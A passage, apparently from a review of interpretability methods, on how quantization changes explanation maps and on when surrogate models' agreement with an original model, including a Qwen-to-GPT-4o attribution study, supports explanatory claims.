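| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.878 | 0.715 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.670 | 0.593 |

DenseNet161's explanation maps stayed nearly the same even at 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps at 8 bits had little in common with the original network's. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not reliably indicate whether quantization preserves a network's explanations.

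The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The averages seem to include images on which the prediction changed, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the individual networks. In its one illustrated example, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 92% to 54% at 8 bits, so the prediction had nearly changed. LIME's random sampling also adds noise, and the paper reports no comparison of two LIME runs on the same network. DenseNet161's results suggest that this noise can be small, but it could be larger for EfficientNet-B0.

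The choice of explanation method also matters, since MobileNetV2 looks fairly stable under Grad-CAM but unstable under LIME. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, argue that no claim about stability is valid until it has been checked with several methods. For language models, *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that quantization's effect on explanation quality varied with the model and the quantization method, and that quantized models sometimes gave better explanations.

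Rabbi and colleagues tested the maps by removing the regions that each map ranked highest, then restoring them, and tracking the network's confidence. By this test, the maps for the quantized networks were about as good as those for the originals, even though they differed. To explain the decisions of a deployed quantized network, an engineer should therefore make the maps from that network rather than reuse the original's.

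### When measured agreement is enough

Surrogates can still be useful despite these failures, because few people need one that matches the original everywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate for a declared task. Researchers would state which questions it should answer and on which inputs, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors.

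A random sample of ordinary inputs is enough to estimate how often the surrogate gives the original's answer on such inputs. If the two models disagree on 20 of 1,000 sampled inputs, they agree about 98% of the time, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. This estimate holds however differently the two models work inside, as long as future inputs come from the same source.

Testing whether a surrogate matches the original on a rare behaviour requires a separate sample of that behaviour. A random 1,000 inputs would contain only about five examples of something that occurs 0.5% of the time. Even if the surrogate matched the original on all five, its true disagreement rate on such inputs could be as high as 45%. Matching on 300 examples collected for the purpose would lower that limit to 1%.

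The test also has to measure what the claim is about. Agreement on answers can support a claim about answers, but a claim about which sentences matter requires deleting sentences from the input to both models, and a claim about mechanism requires intervening on the original model. Even a good fit may not identify a single mechanism, because several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Researchers then have to run tests for which those explanations predict different results, or report all of them.

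Finally, the surrogate has to beat a simple baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could still predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. Better-than-chance prediction from a trained model's activations is therefore weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

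Chlenski and colleagues give an example that meets most of these conditions. They used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o, a closed model. On the third of questions where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, the two models had the same top sentence 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's top sentence 63% of the time, and chance would give 29%. On the other questions, Qwen's top sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time.

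A researcher can identify the favourable questions using only Qwen, although Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help. Pairs of models that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on attributions (a rank correlation of 0.94), so agreement on predictions was useful for choosing a surrogate.

The method worked much better when Qwen's answer was "true", probably because one sentence often states a true answer outright, while a false answer may depend on what the passage leaves out. It also worked poorly for the closed models' mistakes. Among the favourable questions that a closed model got wrong, Qwen picked the same top sentence 66 to 80% of the time when it made the same mistake, but only 40 to 49% when it answered correctly.
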